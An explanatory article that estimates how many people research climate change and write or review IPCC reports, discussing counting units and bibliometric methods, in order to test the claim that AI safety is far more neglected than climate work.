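# How Many People Work on Climate Change and on AI Safety

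## What does a headcount measure, and why compare these two fields?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth, caused mainly by burning fossil fuels, and the resulting changes in weather, seas and ecosystems. AI safety is research, policy and other work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scientists have studied the warming effect of carbon dioxide since the nineteenth century, and people now work on climate change in universities, ministries, charities and energy companies in nearly every country. AI safety is a much younger field, and much of its work happens at a few AI companies, university groups and non-profit institutes. People who give career advice or award grants sometimes compare the two, because the size of a field helps them estimate how much one more worker would add.

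The claim behind the comparison is that one more person does more good working on the risks from AI than on climate change, because far fewer people work on AI risks. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in 2026, makes a version of this claim and estimates that only a few thousand people work on those risks. Either the count or the inference drawn from it could be wrong without the other. Someone could count both fields perfectly and still be mistaken about how much an extra person achieves.

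### What belongs to each field

AI safety addresses several dangers. 80,000 Hours lists AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, small groups that use AI to seize power, and easier access to weapons such as engineered pathogens. Technical AI safety is research on the systems themselves. Some researchers try to make models do what people want, and keep doing it as the models grow more capable; others try to work out why an existing model acts as it does. AI alignment is the part of technical safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Work against misuse is safety work but not alignment, because a perfectly obedient model could still help its user build a weapon, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Non-technical AI safety is policy, governance, strategy and advocacy. The field has no sharp boundary. AI also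 causes harm today, for instance through biased decisions and the faked videos that scammers use, and a count that includes everyone working on those problems will be larger than one limited to catastrophic risks.

Climate research has three branches, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose volunteer authors assess published climate research, divides its main reports the same way. Physical climate science is the study of how the atmosphere, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases, including how much warming a given amount of emissions causes and how much carbon escapes from thawing permafrost. Research on impacts and adaptation covers how warming affects harvests, coastlines, health and wildlife, and how people can adjust, for example with sea walls or cooler buildings. Mitigation research covers ways to limit warming by cutting emissions or removing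 carbon dioxide from the air, and it involves engineers, economists and political scientists. This branch is the hardest to define, because a chemist who improves a battery contributes to mitigation even if she never thinks about the climate, and the people who install and run the equipment do climate work but not research.

These boundaries matter because one field can be defined more broadly than the other. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, so "combating malaria" will beat "global health". 80,000 Hours comes close to this mistake when it illustrates the AI gap by comparing its count of a few thousand AI workers with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, which it describes as just one of many organisations in environmental protection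 and climate change. The AI count covers people who focus on the most important AI risks, while the Nature Conservancy figure covers its entire staff, including accountants and forest wardens.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The inference that each worker does more good in a field with few workers comes from a method that donors first used to choose among causes. GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, set up GiveWell Labs to search beyond the charities it usually recommended. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) described the project's main focus as "strategic cause selection". A year later, GiveWell (2013) said it would ask about each cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes that combined significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", meaning under-investment relative to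 other causes. Climate change was one of the first four causes it examined. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

80,000 Hours carried the method over from donations to careers. Its early version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, asked whether a cause was important, tractable and uncrowded. The step to numbers came in late 2014, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who wrote on priority-setting for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined the three factors as ratios. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives them as follows, with "scale" and "importance" meaning the same thing:

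- scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When the three ratios are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra person or dollar. In ordinary use, neglectedness means how few resources, in people or money, already go to a problem relative to its size. In the formula, the first ratio accounts for the problem's size, so neglectedness is just the proportional increase from adding one person, which is 1/N if N people already work on the problem. Tractability took its present form at 80,000 Hours somewhat later. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records the move from a qualitative score to the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

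80,000 Hours converts the ratios into points, with two points for each factor of ten. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff gets 6 points for neglectedness, and a problem with 100,000 gets 2. Its rule of thumb is to be reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice when total scores differ by 4 or more, and to treat a smaller difference as a close call. This gives a rough test for the headcounts. If scale and tractability are equal, a ratio of 100 to 1 gives a difference of exactly 4 points, which meets the threshold, while a ratio of about 32 to 1 gives only 3. A threefold error in the count can therefore change the result, and such errors are easy to make in fields whose boundaries are this unclear.

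### One more worker among 1,000 or 100,000

Why should the 1/N matter at all? The usual answer is diminishing returns: the first people to arrive take the easiest and most useful tasks, and later arrivals get what is left. The simplest way to write this down is to let the total benefit B grow with the logarithm of the number of workers:

B = k ln N + c

Here k and c are constants. The extra benefit from one more worker is the slope of that curve, k/N. Each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of progress.

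In a hypothetical example, one field has 1,000 workers, another has 100,000, and doubling either workforce produces 100 units of benefit. The small field needs 1,000 newcomers to gain those 100 units, while the large one needs 100,000. The next person to join adds about 0.14 units in the small field and about 0.0014 in the large one, a hundredfold difference that matches the ratio of the two headcounts. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* states that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

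The result leans on four assumptions.

1. *Equal scale.* If solving the large field's problem were worth 100 times as much, the advantage would vanish. 80,000 Hours does not rest its case on neglectedness alone: it says that factory farming is even more neglected than AI risk, and ranks AI higher because of the scale of what could go wrong.
2. *Equal tractability.* A doubling has to solve the same share of each problem. This is also where 80,000 Hours puts what it calls indirect effort, meaning useful work by people with other aims, such as a company that improves solar panels for profit. It usually leaves such people out of N and lowers the tractability score instead. Anyone who adds them to N has to raise the tractability score to match, or the same effort counts against the problem twice.
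3. *The same curve.* Returns have to be logarithmic in both fields, with the same k.
4. *Equally able workers.* The newcomer has to be as good at one job as at the other. By 80,000 Hours' own estimate, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, so a person with a real gift for climate work could cancel most or all of a hundredfold gap.

The third assumption has had the most theoretical work. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to the benefit of solving them. About as many problems take ten person-years as take a hundred. If people solve the easiest ones first, each tenfold step up in difficulty yields about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work, so benefit grows logarithmically with work. The pattern mostly holds if people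 choose problems less well. In one of his toy models, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last and equal effort across all of them at once, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, while a logarithmic curve would give a factor of 2. He doubts that real fields behave that way, since more work on a subject tends to open new questions.

Some evidence also comes from outside the model. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, and new drug approvals in the United States show it too.

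But the logarithmic curve fits worst at the beginning and the end of a field, and AI safety is near its beginning. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. It is unclear how well a count of such contributors tracks progress. Under a square root, the return to one more worker is proportional to 1/√N, so it falls much more slowly than under a logarithm. If both invented fields followed a square root, the hundredfold advantage would shrink to tenfold. If the small field followed a square root and the large one a logarithm, calculating the ratio would require knowing how much progress each field had made, as well as the headcounts. According to 80,000 Hours, returns can even increase while fewer than about 100 people work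 on an issue, though AI safety has grown past that point. Critics have also objected more broadly to counting neglect in a field's favor, and a later variant of the framework, by William MacAskill and colleagues, replaces neglectedness with a factor that allows for constant or increasing returns.

A headcount also leaves out past work, and this omission favours the claim. Malaria nets last about two years, so only this year's and last year's spending on them matters. For a one-off discovery such as a vaccine, 80,000 Hours notes, all the work that anyone has ever put in counts. A good deal of climate research and AI safety research is like the vaccine. Since climate research has been going for far longer, a count of people at work today probably understates how much more effort has gone into it than into AI safety.

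### People, full-time equivalents, authors and jobs

Published counts of N come in four units. A count of *people*, or headcount, includes everyone who does any of the work, once each. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two half-time workers make one FTE. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (2023) defines a researcher's FTE as the hours actually spent on research and development, divided by the hours people conventionally work in the same period. A count of *distinct authors* comes from a publication database and includes each name once, however many papers it appears on. A count of *jobs* includes each post. For example, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, the monthly US household survey counts someone with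 two jobs once, while the payroll survey counts both jobs.

An invented research group of ten shows how far the units drift apart within a single year.

| Members of the group | People | FTEs | Jobs | Distinct authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full-time researchers, one employer each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Three lecturers who give half their time to the topic | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Two policy analysts who split a full week between two institutes and publish nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
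| **Total** | **10** | **8.5** | **12** | **6** |

The same ten people can correctly be counted as 6, 8.5, 10 or 12. The author count, 6, is the least stable of these totals. If the six who publish had nine co-authors outside the group, such as statisticians and students, a literature search would return 15 names.

A headcount also grows with the length of the period searched. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found 15,153,100 distinct author identifiers across all of science in the database Scopus for 1996 to 2011. Only 150,608 of them had published in every one of those 16 years. Both numbers describe the scientific workforce, but the first is about 100 times the second. The smaller group still wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers.

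The weak point of FTE counts is who supplies the data. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) argue that UNESCO's total of 7.8 million FTE researchers in 2013 misses many people because it relies on reports from employers in the G20 countries. They also estimate headcounts from surveys of individuals, and define a researcher as anyone who does research and development as a primary or secondary part of their job. This generous definition counts each of the three lecturers in the table as a whole researcher.

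Mixed units are most misleading in a ratio. Counts of AI safety workers usually start from the staff lists of specialist organisations, while counts of climate researchers often start from publications. Dividing the climate count by the AI safety count then compares everyone who has ever written a climate paper with people who hold a dedicated job, so the ratio can be several times too large even if both counts are accurate.

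## How many people do research on climate change?

There is no register of climate researchers. The work requires no licence, and the people who do it are spread across departments of physics, ecology, economics, law and civil engineering. Official research statistics usually sort researchers by broad discipline, so they group glaciologists with volcanologists and don't count climate researchers separately. Estimates therefore have to be inferred, usually from published papers and occasionally from a survey of employers. They range from a few thousand people to more than 1.6 million, mostly because the sources cover different groups of people.

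### The 1.6 million names in Project Cosmos

The largest figure for the number of people in the field is a by-product of a ranking of the most-cited climate scientists. Carbon Brief (2026), a UK website that covers climate science and policy, published the ranking in June 2026, drawing on a database called Project Cosmos.

Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* describes how the team built the database. The team first extracted every reference from the IPCC's main and special reports since 1990, then looked up what each of those works cites. Next, it collected the studies that cite an IPCC report or chapter. Finally, it added everything published by the end of 2025 in 22 journals devoted entirely to human-caused climate change, and everything those papers cite.

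| What Carbon Brief collected | Distinct publications |
|---|---|
| Works that IPCC reports cite | 106,782 |
| Works that those works cite | 1,383,877 |
| Studies that cite an IPCC report or chapter | 167,740 |
| Papers in 22 climate-only journals | 51,804 |
| Works that those papers cite | 641,917 |
| **All of these, each counted once** | **1,816,639** |

The rows add up to about 2.35 million because the same publication can enter by several routes. The 1.8 million that remain have more than 1.6 million distinct authors between them. (Carbon Brief's *Cosmos 500*, the ranking itself, refers more vaguely to "hundreds of thousands" of authors.)

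The figure of 1.6 million is far too high as a count of people who work on climate change today. About three-quarters of the publications are in the table's second row, which can include works unrelated to climate. For example, if the IPCC cites a paper on crop yields and that paper cites a statistics textbook, the textbook's author is counted. The oldest publication in the database is a Latin translation, printed in 1483, of an ancient Greek treatise on plants. Carbon Brief acknowledges that not every publication focuses on climate change.

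Many of the authors have also stopped working. Phil Jones, ranked second, is an emeritus professor, and Francis Stuart Chapin III, ranked third, has retired. Eugenia Kalnay, ranked 44th, died in 2024, and the highest-ranked woman, the political economist Elinor Ostrom, died in 2012. Most of the others in the database are less famous and much harder to trace, and some wrote one relevant paper decades ago and then moved to another subject or left research.

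The 1.6 million figure isn't a maximum either. A young researcher who has published only in general journals since the last round of IPCC reports and has never cited the IPCC could be missing, as could anyone whose work never appears in print. But the number of people missing is almost certainly small compared with the surplus. Ioannidis and colleagues found that only about 1% of authors across all of science published every year. If the same were true of the Cosmos authors, about 16,000 of them would publish every year. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that climate authors follow the general pattern, and Carbon Brief has not opened the database for outsiders to check. But it suggests how few of the 1.6 million may be career climate researchers.

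### What makes a paper a climate paper?

Counting only people who published in a single year excludes nearly all researchers who have died or retired. The total also varies by a factor of about four depending on which papers are counted as being about climate change.

*Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*, by Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues (2024), gives the strictest of the recent counts. They counted three groups of articles in Web of Science, a large database of academic journals: any article with a distinctive climate-change term in its title, every article in specialist climate journals, and articles in partly climate-focused journals if their titles matched a looser list of terms. This gave 129,494 articles for 1990 to 2021, including 57,351 from the last six years, or about 9,600 a year over those six years. Khojasteh later extended the data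 to 2024, and *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, a 2025 newsletter article, put the current pace at more than 14,000 papers a year.

*A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (Fu and Waltman, 2021) used a simpler search. It looked for six phrases, including "global warming" and "climate variability", in titles and abstracts, and kept only journal articles. It found 15,311 articles for 2018, just under 1% of all publications in the database that year.

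Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx (2016) designed a much wider search in *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics*. They took 29,396 papers with "climate change" or a close variant in the title, listed the most common keywords, and used these to find synonyms such as "greenhouse gas" and "global temperature". They then searched titles, keywords and abstracts for the synonyms, and added any paper with the letters "climat" in its title or keywords. This brought in papers on how plants and animals acclimatise, which they had to remove. They left out "climate variability", one of Fu and Waltman's six phrases, because it also appears in biological and medical studies that have little to do with climate change. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020) repeated this search in *A topography of climate change research* and found 406,191 publications up to the end of 2018, with more than 40,000 in 2018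 alone.

For around 2018, counts of climate papers in the same database are roughly 10,000, 15,000 or 40,000. Callaghan told the newsletter that his count and Khojasteh's probably differ because of whether the search covers only titles or also abstracts and keywords. "There is no perfect query," he said. A title search finds papers mainly about climate change, while an abstract search also finds papers by, for example, a chemist who mentions greenhouse gases in the first sentence to explain why a new material matters. Whether that chemist counts as a climate researcher depends on the definition used.

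Machine learning hasn't settled the question so far either. Callaghan and colleagues used a topic model, a program that learns which words tend to occur together, to sort the 378,000 publications that had abstracts into 140 topics. But the keyword search had already determined which publications were included. The model is more useful for showing what kinds of researchers wrote the publications. Besides expected topics such as oceans, ice and clouds, it found membranes, adsorption, cement and genes. About 66% of the publications are in natural-science journals, 26% in engineering and technology and 10% in the social sciences (the shares overlap because some journals belong to more than one category).

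*Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)* (2026) applied text classification only to research on climate and health. It covers 22,695 records, and their number grew by about 10% a year. Many of the people who write such papers are presumably doctors and epidemiologists, and medicine accounts for only about 2% of the literature that Callaghan and colleagues mapped.

### From papers to people

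The closest thing to a published count of active climate researchers comes from James Lawrence Powell, an American geologist. He counted publishing scientists three times, because he needed the total to calculate what share of them reject human-caused warming.

Powell (2012) found that 33,690 authors wrote 13,950 articles on "global warming" or "global climate change" from 1991 to November 2012. An update, *Why Climate Deniers Have No Scientific Credibility* (Powell, 2014), found that 9,136 authors wrote 2,258 articles in the next thirteen and a half months. *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (Powell, 2015) found 69,406 authors in 2013 and 2014 alone.

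Nearly all of that jump comes from one new search term, "climate change." According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, Powell added it to his two earlier phrases and found 24,210 papers for the two years. His yield rose from about 2,000 papers a year to about 12,000. Skeptical Science disputes Powell's conclusion about the scientific consensus, but that dispute is about how to read the abstracts and doesn't affect the number of authors.

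The figure of 69,406 is useful because it covers a short period and counts people directly. But it is more than a decade old, and it counts a student who helped with one paper the same as a professor who wrote ten. Khojasteh and colleagues found that the number of climate papers grew by 7.3% a year between 2014 and 2021. If the number of authors has grown at the same rate, repeating Powell's count for 2023 and 2024 would give about 140,000 people.

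In Powell's three counts, there were 4.0 distinct authors per paper over thirteen months, 2.9 over two years and 2.4 over 22 years. The ratio falls with a longer period or a wider search because more of the papers are by people already counted. Shorter author lists in the 1990s may also explain part of the difference. Multiplying a yearly number of papers by a ratio from a long period therefore underestimates the number of people.

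The general conversion needs three numbers:

researchers = papers per year × authors per paper ÷ papers per researcher per year

This estimate uses Khojasteh's 14,000 papers, because climate change is central to them, and assumes five authors per paper as a reasonable middle value. Powell's thirteen-month count gives at least four authors per paper; it counts each name only once, which can only lower the average. *Global research trends at the intersection of climate change and parasitic diseases*, which covers 2000 to 2025, reports 33,078 authors for what works out at about 7,300 articles, or at least 4.5 each. Research teams have probably grown since Powell's counts. Khojasteh and colleagues found that for every 100 papers whose authors all worked in one country, there were 5 with authors from several countries in 1990 and nearly 60 in 2021.

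The last number, papers per researcher, is the weakest. It has no good source, so the table simply tries one, two and three.

| Authors per paper | One climate paper each per year | Two each | Three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56,000 | 28,000 | 18,700 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 35,000 | 23,300 |
| 6 | 84,000 | 42,000 | 28,000 |

If 14,000 papers have five authors each and each researcher writes two papers, the estimate is 35,000 people. Varying only the last two numbers, within limits that few people in the field would find strange, gives estimates from 18,700 to 84,000. Starting from 40,000 papers nearly triples every estimate in the table and raises the middle one to 100,000.

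The left-hand column is also roughly a headcount of a year's authors, while the right-hand column is closer to a count of FTEs. The left-hand column would be a true headcount if everyone who published on climate that year did so just once. Powell's ratio of four distinct authors per paper suggests that this is not far off, and gives 56,000 authors for 14,000 papers. If a full-time researcher's name goes on three papers a year, whatever their subject, each appearance as an author of a climate paper represents a third of a working year. The 70,000 appearances on those 14,000 papers then add up to about 23,000 FTEs. Much of this work comes from people who spend most of their time on something else.

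Researchers can differ widely in how much they publish on climate, so an average of two papers each describes neither occasional nor prolific authors well. The study of parasitic diseases found that only 446 of 33,078 authors (1.35%) had written five or more of the papers in 25 years, but that this group had contributed to almost 45% of them. Some of the other authors may write regularly about climate in areas unrelated to parasites, so the 1.35% may understate the share who publish often on climate. Philippe Ciais, who tops Carbon Brief's ranking, has written or co-written almost 1,300 studies.

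Names also cause errors in author counts. A database can count two people who both publish as Y. Wang as one author, or count one person who sometimes uses a middle initial as two. These errors partly cancel, but a figure like 69,406 is still approximate.

### Rankings, societies and a staff survey

In 2021 the news agency Reuters published its Hot List of the 1,000 most influential climate scientists. It is the best-known list of climate scientists but the least useful for counting them. According to the University of Reading, which had 13 scientists on the list, Reuters scored people on three things: how many climate studies they had published over three decades that at least one other scientist had cited, how often others cited their work compared with similar studies, and how much attention it got in the press, on social media and in policy papers. The data ran to December 2020, according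 to the IAMC, an association of teams that model the economy and the climate together.

Reuters chose to list 1,000 scientists, so that number doesn't measure the size of the field. The pool they were drawn from would be more informative, but published descriptions give its size in papers, not people. WIA Report's *The Lack of Gender Diversity in Climate Change Research* (2021) mentions hundreds of thousands of climate papers in Dimensions, the research database that Reuters used. The lead reporter, Maurice Tamman, warned in *Reuters spotlights top researchers pushing the climate change debate* that the list favours older scientists and works against those who have left academia. The 1,372 "top climate experts" in a 2010 study cited by Haunschild and colleagues are also a selection from the field, as are the IPCC's authors.

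Counting members of scientific societies doesn't work much better. The American Geophysical Union also admits people who study earthquakes and other planets, and many members of the American Meteorological Society are weather forecasters. Staff totals at large research centres have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a national weather service employs forecasters, engineers and administrators as well as climate scientists.

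A survey that asks employers who does the work avoids this problem, and Australia has carried one out. The Australian Academy of Science's *Review of Australia’s climate science capability reveals a mixed picture* (2017) reports about 420 full-time equivalent research staff across the country's universities and research agencies. They worked on observing, understanding and modelling the climate, and on climate services, which turn the results into information that farmers and planners can use. The Academy limited the review to roughly the subjects of the IPCC's report on physical science, leaving out research on impacts and adaptation. The count includes some work that isn't about human-caused climate change, such as predicting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

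We can scale this up to a world estimate using Australia's share of climate papers. Haunschild and colleagues counted 169,553 climate papers for 1980 to 2012, and 10,555 of them, about 6.2%, had an author in Australia. If Australia also had 6.2% of the world's physical climate scientists, there were about 6,700 FTEs worldwide in 2017. But a paper by an Australian and a German counts once for each country, so the national shares add up to more than 100%. The counts for the 32 most productive countries add up to about 221,000 papers. Australia's share of that sum is 4.8%, which raises the world estimate to about 8,800 FTEs.

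Even this estimate may be too low. Australia's 4.8% share covers all climate papers, and Fu and Waltman found that Australian researchers concentrate on adaptation and policy. Australia's share of physical science papers is probably smaller, which would make the world total larger. The calculation also assumes that a full-time scientist produces about as many papers in Australia as anywhere else. But it starts from people whom employers identified as climate scientists, and it doesn't require guessing how many papers each writes in a year.

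### Two ranges

A defensible range for the number of *core climate scientists* worldwide in the mid-2020s is 15,000 to 40,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs). These are people whose main job is research on the climate, its effects or ways to limit warming.

The lower end rests mainly on the Australian survey, which implies 6,700 to 8,800 FTEs in physical climate science alone in 2017. About two-thirds of climate papers were in natural-science journals (Callaghan et al.), but that includes all of ecology, so physical climate science must account for a smaller share. If staff numbers are roughly proportional to papers, all three branches of climate research employed at least 10,000 to 13,000 FTEs in 2017, and the literature has kept growing since. The upper end comes from the conversion table, using six authors per paper and two papers per researcher. The middle of that table's right-hand column,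 about 23,000, is as good a single guess as any.

A defensible range for *all researchers who publish on climate change* in a given year is 100,000 to 250,000 people. If the number of papers has not grown since 2018, multiplying the 40,000 papers from the wider search by Powell's lower ratio of 2.9 authors per paper gives about 116,000 people. If the number has grown by 7.3% a year, it reached about 60,000 in 2024, which gives 240,000 people at four authors per paper. Powell's own count, brought forward to 2023 and 2024, is about 140,000.

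Both ranges miss people who do research but don't publish it in indexed journals, such as some consultants and company engineers. Callaghan and colleagues point out that their search also misses relevant studies, for example on energy policy, that never mention climate change. The core range is more comparable to a count of AI safety staff, since the wider one includes everyone who contributed to even one paper that year.

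## How many people write and review the IPCC reports?

The IPCC publishes its authors' names, so they are much easier to count than climate researchers in general. On 18 August 2025 the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 experts to its Seventh Assessment Report, whose three main volumes are due from mid-2028. In the same announcement it credited "thousands of people" with contributing to its work. The 664 experts fill three senior roles, while the thousands also include people who supplied a few paragraphs or commented on a draft.

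### Roles, selection and pay

Three working groups each write one main volume: Working Group I on physical science, Working Group II on impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III on mitigation. *Coordinating lead authors* organise a chapter, and *lead authors* draft its sections. *Review editors* check that the authors deal properly with comments on their drafts. A physical-science chapter usually has two or three coordinating lead authors, 12 to 15 lead authors, and two or three review editors, according to *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023).

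*Contributing authors* provide expertise on a particular point, and sometimes supply just a figure. *Expert reviewers* comment on the first and second drafts, and *government reviewers* also comment on the second.

Scientists cannot apply directly to the IPCC for the three senior roles. They apply to their country's focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards only some of the names (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Accredited observer organisations and members of the IPCC's elected Bureau can also nominate people. The Bureau members who lead each working group then choose. According to the IPCC (2025), they look for a range of expertise, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.

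Contributing authors and expert reviewers need no nomination. According to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*, coordinating lead authors or support staff recruit contributing authors, as well as the chapter scientists who give author teams technical help. Anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer to review, and the IPCC also invites all the nominees it turned down, about 3,100 people for the Seventh Assessment.

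The IPCC does not pay these authors or reviewers for their time. If a professor writes a chapter during working hours, her university is in effect paying for it. Governments and observer organisations are supposed to cover their nominees' travel, and an IPCC trust fund helps experts from poorer countries. However, the IPCC (2025) warned governments in August 2025 that it might be able to support only a limited number.

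The paid workers are the support staff. Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024), who had worked in the support units, write in *Back to basics for the IPCC* that only the Secretariat in Geneva has permanent posts. Each working group also has a technical support unit, whose staff are on short contracts. The government of a country that supplies one of the group's two leaders, in practice a developed country, hosts and pays for the unit.

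A count that adds up the staff of organisations would include only the Secretariat and support units from the IPCC, because IPCC authors are already on the staff lists of universities, research institutes and ministries. Adding the 664 to a count of climate researchers would count most of them twice.

### 664 experts, from 111 countries or from 90

The IPCC chose the 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, or about 18% of them. It had appointed 721 people for the Sixth Assessment Report, which it completed in 2023, so the number fell by 8%.

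The IPCC says that the 664 come from 111 countries, while Tandon, writing for Carbon Brief, counted 90. The IPCC's website lists each author's country of work and country of citizenship. Tandon used the country of work, because older reports don't give citizenship. The IPCC probably counted citizenships, since it says that 51% of the experts come from developing countries and economies in transition. That is close to the 50% that Tandon found for citizens of the global south and well above the 42% she found for people who work there. The two methods give very different results for the UK, where 59 authors work but 28 of them are citizens of other countries.

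Another 97 experts are writing a special report on climate change and cities, due in March 2027. The IPCC chose them from 1,201 nominations. It counts 56 countries among them, while Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s special report on cities is its first with majority women authorship*, which again counts by place of work, gives 54. The two teams have 761 places in total, but perhaps slightly fewer people, since someone could serve on both.

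Totals for the Sixth Assessment vary more, and people sometimes quote them interchangeably. The IPCC originally appointed 721 people, but in a later fact sheet the IPCC (2024) gives 743 and notes that the number can change as authors resign or join. The three finished volumes credit 234, 270 and 278 people, a total of 782. The total for a whole assessment cycle, the five to seven years in which the IPCC produces one full set of reports, is higher still because it includes the special reports. TIB Hannover's *IPCC AR6 Authors*, a directory drawn from IPCC data, lists 932 people in 1,164 roles. The best comparison for the new 664 is the 721, since both are initial appointments to the three main volumes.

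### Where the "thousands" come from

These totals are all below 1,000. The most complete figures for the other roles are for Working Group I of the Sixth Assessment. The IPCC breaks down the group's 234 authors and review editors, Connors and colleagues counted the contributing authors, and an IPCC infographic gives the number of reviewers.

| Role in Working Group I, Sixth Assessment | Number |
|---|---|
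| Coordinating lead authors | 31 |
| Lead authors | 167 |
| Review editors | 36 |
| Contributing authors | 615 people |
| Expert reviewers | 1,891 people |
| Government reviewers | 47 governments |

The rows overlap. Of the 615 contributing authors, 135 were also lead or coordinating lead authors in the same working group who had helped with another chapter. If they are counted only once, the volume had 714 authors, editors and contributors. The expert reviewers bring the total to about 2,600, or somewhat less if some contributors also reviewed drafts. The last row counts governments, each of which may have asked several officials to read the draft.

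The reviewers and governments sent Working Group I 78,007 comments over three rounds. That is about 41 per expert reviewer, or slightly fewer without the governments' comments. The Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* gives more than 62,000 comments for Working Group II and more than 59,000 for Working Group III, so the three volumes received at least 199,000 in total.

If reviewers of the other two volumes also wrote about 41 comments each, those volumes had about 2,900 reviewers and the whole assessment had roughly 4,800, though some people surely reviewed more than one volume. Another 41 of Working Group I's contributing authors were authors in the other two groups, which leaves 439 from outside, or nearly two for every author and review editor. At that rate, the three volumes together had almost 1,500 outside contributors. This may be too high, because the figure in the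 IPCC's fact sheet is only "many hundreds".

Adding the 782 authors and review editors brings the total to about 7,000 people at most. "Thousands of scientists" fairly describes everyone who took part, roughly two-thirds of whom were reviewers, but it is wrong as a description of the people who wrote the reports.

### How much working time is this?

People often convert part-time work into full-time equivalents (FTEs) by guessing the share of working time it takes. If each of the 664 experts gave a quarter of their working time, they would amount to 166 FTEs. A measured number of hours would be better, but the most detailed survey of IPCC authors doesn't provide one. Connors and colleagues received answers from 152 of Working Group I's 234 authors and review editors, but none of their 80 questions was about how many hours people had worked.

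The best official guide to each author's workload is the IPCC's August 2025 letter to governments, which describes it as "several months of work in addition to attending meetings." Authors are expected to attend four main meetings. The IPCC (2025) timetable for Working Group I allows five days each for the first two, in December 2025 and April 2026, so four meetings of that length would take about a month of working days. If "several months" means three to six, each author works four to seven months, including meetings, over the roughly 30 months between the first meeting and mid-2028.

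| Average share of working time | Basis | FTEs from 664 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Three months' work plus meetings | 89 |
| 23% | Six months' work plus meetings | 155 |
| 25% | The simple guess | 166 |
| 50% | Twice the simple guess | 332 |

The guess of a quarter is slightly above what the IPCC tells governments to expect, but it may be about right for the more committed authors. Slade and colleagues report that Sixth Assessment authors gave far more time than they had expected to, and that their families and other work suffered. Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free* describes two authors, Piers Forster and Joeri Rogelj, who had spent hundreds of hours in virtual meetings. Three hundred hours would be about two months of full-time work, not counting any writing. The pandemic made that cycle unusually long, but the pressure has other causes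 too. Authors interviewed by Day and Meadows (2026) for *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle* linked their shortage of time to the difficulty of summarising a huge literature with colleagues spread around the world.

Other authors do much less. Connors and colleagues describe lead authors who "disappear" partway through and leave the rest of the team to do their share. Those people were also the least likely to fill in the survey, so if it had asked about hours, the average would probably have been too high. Review editors also have a lighter job and attend two meetings instead of four. For all 664 people, an average of 13% to 25% of full-time work seems reasonable, or about 90 to 165 FTEs.

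The thousands of other contributors and reviewers add little work for their number. If each of the 199,000 comments took an hour, including the time spent reading the draft, they took 117 years of work at 1,700 hours a year, or 47 FTEs over 30 months. If 1,500 contributing authors gave two weeks each, they would add about 26 more. The hour and the two weeks are guesses, but the total would change substantially only if they were several times too low. On these assumptions, authors, contributors and reviewers together come to roughly 160 to 240 FTEs, excluding paid staff.

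### Why the author list doesn't track the field

Even 240 FTEs would be less than 2% of the lowest estimate for core climate scientists, 15,000 FTEs. The IPCC's list also doesn't grow and shrink with the field, so it isn't a useful indicator of the field's size. Between the Sixth and Seventh Assessments, nominations rose by about a third, from roughly 2,800 to 3,771, while appointments fell.

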